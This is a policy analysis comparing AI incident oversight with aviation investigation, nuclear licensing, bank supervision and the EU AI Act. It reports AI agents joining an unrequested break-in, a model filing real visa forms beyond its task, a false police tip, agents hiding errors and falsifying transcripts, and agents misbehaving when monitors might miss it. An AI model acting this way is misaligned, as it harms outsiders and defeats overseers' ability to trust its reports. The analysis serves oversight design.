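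OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. More worryingly, METR acknowledged that in some drafting and editing decisions it considered the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders to investigate, a risk the NTSB doesn't face when it investigates Boeing. METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about this is a reason to trust it.

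Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had no more success in getting the raw evidence. In a letter of September 2, he told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI itself as the source of disaster, and want engineers to study the whole system of people, machines and incentives around it. The break-in supports their method, since many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and staff had missed earlier warnings. But it weakens their objection, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. An investigator would need to understand why the models behaved that way as well as why the company failed to stop them.

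### Incidents too small to report

No law required a fuller inquiry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law, SB 53, requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury, and also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

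Aviation has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. An American airline has to report an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls even if everyone lands safely.

A threshold based on injuries would also miss an incident Anthropic disclosed in October. A model the company was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model never compromised its systems. But the same mistake could have caused harm if the form had been used to move money or order medicine.

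Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have helped little, because most of the delay came before the discovery. Developers therefore need a duty to look for incidents as well as to report them.

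The federal government began to act on incident reporting in October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

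Hoefer explains that, under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. The guidance also covers near misses. Under the guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

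GovAI wants mandatory rules that cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that require independent investigations of the most serious ones. Covering internal use seems particularly important because the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both happened during tests, so rules that apply only after a model's release would have missed them.

However, a near-miss rule for AI could produce too many reports. A pilot might have a few close calls in a career, but an agent that keeps trying a forbidden action could have hundreds in an hour. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that companies log all incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A regulator could collect totals for routine cases and detailed reports for the rest.

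The Irish Times reported in *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) that OpenAI used its own reporting framework in September to disclose six new incidents, including cases in which AI systems hid errors. The disclosures are welcome, but a company that sets its own reporting rules can change them after an embarrassing incident.

### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Senator Josh Hawley later told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned its own, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A congressional investigation can compel people to testify, but it has no permanent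 technical staff like the NTSB's.

In September, experts cited in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) called for a new federal investigative agency, arguing that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a bill that would partly meet this call, but it was still a proposal in the middle of that month.

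In 2022 the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to study major cyberattacks. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable and criticized the company's security culture. But the board had no power to demand evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A similar board for AI would be stronger if Congress established it by law and gave it full-time investigators and the power to demand logs.

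Several other bills concern reporting:

- A House Republican introduced a bill in June that would require developers of advanced AI to report serious safety failures to the federal government (PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026)).
- The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would also require incident reports. In addition, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).
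- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, wrote in September that the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. The FRONTIER Act would also replace the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. If the Act's rules were weaker, or a court struck them down, the country could have less reporting than before.

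Creating an investigator wouldn't guarantee that anyone learns from its work. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that countries publish final reports on only about half of the air accidents they investigate under international rules. Those reports are generally due within a year, but China still hasn't published one on a 2022 crash. Countries usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the plane down on purpose.

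AI investigators would probably face both problems. Few experts understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and many of those experts work for developers. Governments and companies would also have reasons to withhold reports, including national security and trade secrets. A law could require the investigator to publish at least a summary by a fixed date and to explain what it left out.

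### Who can afford to be candid?

A useful incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Lawyers have discouraged such candor after cyberattacks and would have the same incentive after an AI incident.

GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. Aviation rules offer a model for limiting this protection. A pilot's report can spare her a penalty for an honest mistake, but it doesn't excuse a crime, and the victims of a crash can still sue the airline. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's report out of court while leaving the original logs available as evidence. If the law removed the company's liability altogether, a careless developer could avoid the legal consequences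 simply by filing a report.

Most of aviation's reports also come from individuals, who may know about problems that their employers would prefer to ignore. An AI engineer who reports a near miss might lose her job. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel would accept reports from developers and the public, but the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill contains none of the whistleblower protections in an earlier proposal. Pilots have a further reason to speak up because they could be on board in the next crash, while AI engineers seldom face the dangers of their own products so directly.

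### Which AI failures are like plane crashes?

Some AI failures are enough like crashes for existing investigators to handle. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates some road accidents as well as aviation accidents, found that the safety driver had been distracted but also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Kroll and colleagues argue that human backups are generally ineffective because people who aren't actively in control stop paying attention.

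Other incidents happen at a definite moment but are harder to recognize. Hugging Face noticed an attack but didn't know who was behind it. The Philadelphia police received a tip that appeared to come from a person. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would serve the same purpose as the registration number on an aircraft's tail.

AI incident counts are also hard to interpret. Aviation statistics compare accidents with flights, which are easier to define than an AI agent's tasks. If reported AI incidents doubled in a year while agents did ten times as many tasks, the reported rate per task would have fallen by 80 percent. The true rate might still have risen if developers had become worse at detecting incidents. A reporting rule should require developers to disclose how much work their agents did and how closely they monitored it.

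Recording what happened should be easier for AI than for aircraft. A developer can store everything an agent reads and writes, and investigators can rerun the same model to see whether it repeats a mistake. Kroll and colleagues agree that software is easier to trace than many physical products, but find that companies often keep poor records of why they made important decisions. To learn why managers ignored a warning, investigators would need more than logs of the agent's behavior.

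The logs may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Air accident investigators may find that a flight recorder failed, but they don't have to check whether the aircraft falsified the data. Developers should therefore keep a copy of the logs somewhere the agents can't reach. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

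The AI industry also has less reason than the airlines to learn from its failures. A crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general, so airlines benefit from one another's safety. Kroll and colleagues write that the aviation, nuclear power and chemical industries changed when companies recognized that their survival depended on safety, and that technology companies have been much slower to recognize this. In the Hugging Face and visa incidents, the tests that went wrong affected organizations that weren't even their customers.

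Technology companies can work like airlines when their own interests are at stake. Many set an "error budget", which limits how long a service can be down. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When an outage exceeds it, engineers can delay new features until the service is more reliable. They also review each serious outage without looking for someone to blame. Developers could use the same methods for incidents that harm outsiders, but they lose customers over outages, while harm to outsiders may cost them nothing unless a regulator or a court steps in.

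Accident investigation is least useful when a system does harm without an accident. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how sick they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their measure of sickness would cause it. Each patient's score could look ordinary, and there was no crash to prompt an investigation.

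## Do nuclear licensing and bank supervision suit AI developers?

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors examine a company for as long as it operates, not only after something goes wrong. They judge the organization as well as its product. A nuclear inspector, for example, checks whether the operator trains its staff, replaces worn pumps and takes warnings seriously.

AI developers seem to need this kind of attention. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates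 AI models for a living and began a pilot inside OpenAI seven weeks later, but the break-in does support it.

### The license and the safety case

In the United States, nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant describes the site, the reactor, the emergency plans and the ways the plant could fail, and NRC staff question this analysis, often for years. The first operating license lasts up to 40 years. Throughout that time the NRC keeps its own inspectors at the plant, and it can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

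The operator of a nuclear plant can make small changes on its own, but it needs permission for any change that would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. A similar rule would be useful for AI models, but it would be hard to tell in advance which updates should need permission.

In Britain and some other countries, the operator also has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough. To show that a power cut won't melt the fuel, for example, the operator might argue that backup generators will keep the cooling pumps running, and support this with test records and calculations of how fast the fuel heats up. The regulator looks for gaps in the argument, and the operator has to keep the case up to date as the plant ages.

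A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company also writes it. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying must be safe. An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily assume for the same reason that its next model is safe.

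There is little experience of safety cases for AI. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) discuss AI used in nuclear plants and similar settings, and cite two worked examples, both of hypothetical systems. They expect the nuclear industry's demand for certainty to be hard to meet with a traditional safety case.

### Could a developer supply the numbers?

The NRC also has numerical targets, which guide its decisions but aren't conditions of a license. Since 1986 its goal has been for a plant to add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death is roughly 1 in 2,000, so the plant should add no more than about 1 in 2 million a year. NRC staff use a simpler benchmark, that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

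No company can run a reactor for 10,000 years to check, so engineers calculate the risk from smaller failures that they can count. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If those failures are independent, the plant will lose all its power with a yearly probability of

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/200,000.

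Now suppose a flood that occurs once every 1,000 years would cut the outside power and disable both generators. The true risk is then about 200 times higher than in the first calculation. A tsunami flooded backup generators at Fukushima in 2011. As Verma and Williams point out, the plant's designers had chosen the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began.

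An AI developer could try the same calculation. If an agent attempts something forbidden once in a million tasks, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100, then one task in 100 million ends in an undetected violation. At a billion tasks a year, that is ten violations. But multiplying the rates works only if the two failures are independent, and they may not be. The monitor could be a similar model with the same blind spots, or the agent might misbehave mainly when it predicts that the monitor won't notice. One agent's misbehavior can also make another's more likely, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

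Deliberate misuse needs a different method. Nuclear regulators describe an attacker with a certain level of training and equipment and require the plant to withstand that attacker, without trying to calculate the probability of an attack. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer's safeguards to hold for, say, a month against a skilled team with a large budget. Testers could check this without guessing how many such teams exist.

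Unprecedented dangers are the hardest to put numbers on. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish dangers that people can list but can't assign a probability to from dangers that nobody has imagined yet. If a developer gave a precise figure for the chance of losing control of a much more capable model, that figure would mostly reflect its staff's opinions.

Some researchers still support "affirmative safety", a proposal described by Hatz in which a developer must show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance. The limits are vague at present. Özcan found that AI companies tend to watch for a "loosely defined state or condition", and that their response may be just as loosely defined. A regulator could reasonably demand a number now for failures that can be counted, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account. For other risks, it could demand the developer's argument and evidence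 without treating them as a probability.

Nuclear rules also address diffuse harm. The NRC has a second target, for cancer deaths, even though a patient who lives near a plant can't tell whether radiation caused her disease. Regulators can still limit the harm because instruments measure radiation doses and long studies connect those doses to cancer rates, though with less certainty at very low doses. AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose. A regulator could count the applications a hiring program ranks, but the count wouldn't show how much harm each ranking does.

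### Did licensing choke nuclear power?

In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, suggested an agency for AI like the commissions that oversee nuclear power or energy. Critics usually object that licensing stifled the American nuclear industry and would do the same to AI.

The objection has some truth in it. In the 1970s regulators repeatedly changed the rules while plants were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work. Politicians of both parties now think the NRC has been too slow. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up the NRC's reviews, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

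But licensing doesn't explain most of what happened. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as labor supervision rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. Stricter rules may have made some of the extra supervision necessary, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

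The newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, got their licenses in 2012 and started up about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost. Most of the delay and extra cost came after licensing, from unfinished designs and poor construction. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but its construction costs fell for decades.

Licensing delays would hurt AI developers more than they have hurt utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about three and a half years to review NuScale's small reactor design, and an AI model would be long out of date by the end of such a review. An AI agency would therefore do better to license the developer and inspect it continuously than to review each model the way the NRC reviews reactors. It should also avoid changing its requirements during a large training run.

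Khanna's critics could make a better argument from the history of the NRC's predecessor. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Verma and Williams blame insufficient separation of such roles for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An AI agency would have the same conflict if Congress also asked it to help American developers stay ahead of China.

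### How examiners watch a bank

The largest American banks have government examiners working in their offices all year. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and check samples of loans. They rate each bank from 1 to 5, using the same categories, and tell it what to fix. If the bank refuses, the examiners' agency can fine it, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice.

Banks also file detailed data every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell write that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution, and that the largest groups even report their spending on consultants and outside lawyers. Regulation makes companies easier to observe, because a bank must keep a compliance department to collect this information and explain it to officials. AI developers have had little reason to build anything similar, although Carpenter and Ezell note that OpenAI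 and Anthropic have staff who document how the companies assess catastrophic risks.

They also report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. That figure comes from federal job statistics and is probably too high, because the statistics also count financial examiners at private firms. Even a quarter of that number would be a very large workforce by the standards of AI oversight.

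Stress tests estimate whether a bank could withstand future losses. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets and must keep at least 4.5 percent. Supervisors estimate that losses in a severe recession would use up 8 points. That would leave the bank with 4 percent, below the minimum, so it has to raise money or take fewer risks now, while it still can.

A stress test's result depends on the scenario supervisors choose. Carpenter and Ezell point out that tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The Federal Reserve made a similar mistake in its severe scenario for 2022, which kept short-term interest rates near zero. Rates instead rose sharply, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank was not yet subject to those tests, but examiners had found many of its weaknesses, and 31 of their warnings were outstanding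 when it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners hadn't pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed, so placing examiners with real powers inside a company doesn't guarantee that they will use those powers.

Carpenter and Ezell compare bank stress tests to the red teaming of AI models. A closer equivalent would test the company rather than the model. A supervisor might ask how long the developer would take to notice if a thousand agents escaped their test environment at once, or if a thief copied the newest model's weights, and whether it could shut everything down. OpenAI would probably have done badly on the escape scenario in the summer of 2026.

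### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. His proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites bank supervisors as a precedent. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

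The team consists of six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

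OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, to see how well they detect behavior such as deception.

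These projects are worthwhile, but they are closer to audits than to continuous supervision. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short of the pledge.

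### Who appoints them, and what can they order?

A bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. Gyges argues that METR also has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic's employees to be independent in the way an accountant must be. METR has been open about such ties. During an earlier project at Anthropic, a METR team member declined a job offer from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

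Evaluators' funding is a separate problem. METR took no payment for that project, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons not to alarm them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

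Banks pay for much of their supervision too, through compulsory fees. This works better when a bank can't choose which regulator it pays. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI developer that can replace its evaluator has even more freedom than Countrywide had.

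AI evaluators have more freedom to publish than bank examiners do. American law keeps bank examination reports secret, while METR can publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that Anthropic decides falls into certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the limits of its access.

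The earlier project shows why redactions matter. From August to October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public from that report, so the report doesn't show how the narrower October terms will work.

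A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and refused to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

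Secrecy does less damage in banking because the examiner's agency sees the evidence and can act on it. METR's staff saw the evidence but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and the legislators who could change the law can't see it. METR couldn't even insist on finishing its inquiry. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, whereas a bank can't choose to leave a line of its quarterly return blank.

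Gyges concludes that METR is no meaningful check, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. This goes too far, because a published warning could still alarm customers, investors and governments. But Gyges is right about the comparison with bank examiners, because METR's evaluators have something like an examiner's access to the company without an examiner's powers.

Governments could supply what is missing by appointing the evaluators, setting a compulsory fee and requiring developers to fix serious problems. Hatz describes proposals for private auditors to check a developer's management and security under public oversight, while a public body carries out the most safety-critical tests. Common methods would also help. In October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic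 plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### Supervising developers and supervising deployers

Supervision of developers can address dangers that arise inside the company: agents that escape a test, stolen weights, weak safeguards against misuse, and managers who ignore warnings. It could also catch faults in a model that would affect every product built on it. If a model tends to mark down résumés with gaps in employment, an examiner at the developer could find this before thousands of employers use it.

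An examiner who supervises an AI developer wouldn't see how each employer uses its hiring program. One employer might tell the program to prefer recent graduates, and another might treat its rankings as final without reading the applications. Similarly, a hospital might use a sound model on patients unlike those it was tested on. Even perfect supervision of the developer would miss these harms, because they arise only when the deployer uses the model.

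When one company both develops and deploys an AI system, requiring it to report data regularly could reveal harm that builds up gradually. If an online marketplace had to report every quarter what share of sales went to new sellers, a supervisor could notice a ten-year decline that no single search would reveal. The supervisor would still have to find out whether the marketplace's ranking program caused the decline.

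Banking has a precedent for supervising deployers as well. Most American mortgage lenders must report data on each application, including the applicant's race, sex and income and whether the lender approved it. Examiners can use the data to look for groups that a lender turns down unusually often, and then compare individual files. They don't need a complaint, so they can find unfairness that no rejected applicant could have detected. But the data only helps if examiners look, and in 2025 one of the main bank regulators told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact, where a policy disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to.

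A regulator could not put resident examiners in every company that uses a hiring program, but it could require large employers to file similar data on the applications their programs rank.

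## What happens when AI is regulated as a product, as in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on much lighter oversight than resident examiners provide. It treats a hiring program as a product, rather like a toy or an elevator. The developer checks the program against legal requirements before selling it, and officials mostly step in later, if something seems to have gone wrong.

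### How a toy gets its CE mark

European product safety law sets broad requirements, such as a rule that the chemicals in a toy must not endanger children's health. Private standards bodies then write technical standards, which might specify how a laboratory should scrape paint off a toy and measure the lead in it. A toymaker doesn't have to follow the standards, but if it does, officials presume the toy meets the legal requirements those standards cover. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

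The toy then needs a conformity assessment. The toymaker can do this itself if it has followed standards that cover all the relevant dangers. Otherwise an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, has to examine the toy. The toymaker then signs a declaration, prints the letters CE on the toy and may sell it anywhere in the EU. A CE mark may therefore mean only that the maker vouches for the toy, whereas a UL mark means that a laboratory has tested a sample. National officials, known as market surveillance authorities, check products on sale and can order recalls.

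The system also helps trade, because a company that meets one set of rules can sell in all 27 member states. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act has the same double purpose. Its first article lists promoting the use of AI alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so they think reading the Act only as a cautious law is a mistake.

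The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education and policing.

### One CV-screening program, step by step

Suppose a software company develops a program that scores CVs and wants to sell it to employers across Europe. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to go through these steps:

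1. **Classification.** Annex III includes programs that evaluate job candidates, so the program is high-risk under Article 6(2). Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as a program that scores candidates does. The developer decides whether an exemption applies, and nobody reviews the decision beforehand.
2. **Design.** Articles 9 to 15 require the developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level, use representative data, document how the program works, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which sets out who in the company is responsible for each of these tasks.
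3. **Standards.** If the developer follows the official standards, Article 40 gives it a presumption of conformity. If there are none, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write "common specifications" under Article 41. Without either, the developer has to work out for itself what the law requires.
4. **Conformity assessment.** Under Article 43(2), the developer's own staff check its quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the program. No notified body takes part.
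5. **Declaration and registration.** The developer signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47), adds the CE mark (Article 48) and enters the program in a public EU database (Article 49).
6. **Use.** Article 26 requires each employer to follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch for problems and tell applicants that it is using the program.
7. **Monitoring and enforcement.** The developer collects evidence of problems (Article 72) and reports serious incidents (Article 73), including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and training data (Article 74) and order the developer to correct or withdraw the program (Article 79). Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Article 99).

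Nobody outside the company has to examine the program before it scores its first applicant. An authority may examine it later, but only if it selects this program from all the products on the market.

The last step reaches further than an employment regulator's powers, because an order to the developer can protect applicants at every employer that uses the program.

### What applies in December 2026?

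Very little of this binds the developer yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most of the bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
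| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Omnibus postponed only Articles 6 to 27, which cover the classification, design and use of high-risk systems. The articles on conformity assessment, the CE mark and monitoring of these systems took effect in August 2026. For now they have little practical effect on a hiring program, because the article that makes it high-risk won't apply for another year.

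Some rules already affect hiring. A company that offers a recruitment chatbot must make sure applicants know they are dealing with a machine, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. European data protection and equality laws also apply to hiring, as they did before the Act.

Legislators justified the delay mainly by saying that many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and that the standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

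An exemption for older systems makes the delay longer than it looks. Under Article 111(2), a hiring program that goes on sale before December 2, 2027 won't have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies. A company that isn't ready therefore has a good reason to launch its program in November 2027. Programs designed for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway, but a private employer could keep using an exempt program for years.

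How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers of hiring programs often replace the model inside them. If regulators treated a new model as a new design, most exemptions might not last long.

### Lead in paint and gaps in a CV

Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights protection, and that this combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They discuss the problem under three themes: technology that changes faster than the law, how a law frames a technology, and institutions that keep working in established ways. In a working paper on the draft Act, Almada and Petit (2022) also described a mismatch between means and ends.

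EU rules allow paint scraped off a toy to release up to 23 milligrams of lead per kilogram. Legislators set that limit in advance and accepted the small risk that remains below it. The limit is the same for every toy, and a laboratory can test whether a toy meets it without knowing anything about the child who will play with it.

Equality law has no such number. Suppose the CV-screening program gives a lower score to anyone who has been out of work for the last two years. This will hurt women more than men, since more women take long breaks to look after children. Under EU law, an employer can use such a rule only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court might accept the rule for surgeons, whose skills may fade without practice, and reject it for receptionists. If a hospital used the program to hire both, the same CE-marked product could be lawful for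 one job and unlawful for the other.

Kaminski and Selbst similarly argue that the Act treats AI systems like "elevators or children's toys, rather than bureaucratic systems for decision-making". An elevator's safety depends largely on its maker, but the fairness of a hiring decision also depends on the employer. The Act lets the developer's instructions determine much of what the employer must do. For example, the developer decides how much human oversight a hiring program needs, and the employer's main duties are to assign competent people and follow the manual.

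They also argue that this kind of regulation assumes a technology should be fixed so that people can use it, and that some remaining harm to rights is acceptable. A regulator who saw the program as part of a bureaucracy would ask whether rejected applicants got reasons and could appeal. The Act does give people the right to have some decisions explained and to complain to an authority, but not to sue for a breach of the Act.

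The two traditions can be combined. American guidelines from 1978 used a numerical threshold to identify hiring methods that needed closer examination. If an employer selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, officials generally treated this as evidence of discrimination. An employer that chose 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women would fall below the threshold, since 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, but it could still defend its method by showing that the job required it. A European standard could also use a number to trigger an inquiry without deciding the outcome.

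### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as having a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards inside. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but doesn't say how much risk to an applicant's rights is acceptable. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies writing the standards, may have to decide that.

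Engineers could set the 30-milliamp limit for sockets by studying how much current kills, but they can't determine from evidence how large a gap between men's and women's scores is tolerable. If the committee picks a figure, engineers will have made a political decision, but if it only tells developers to measure the gap and record their response, each developer will decide how large a gap to tolerate.

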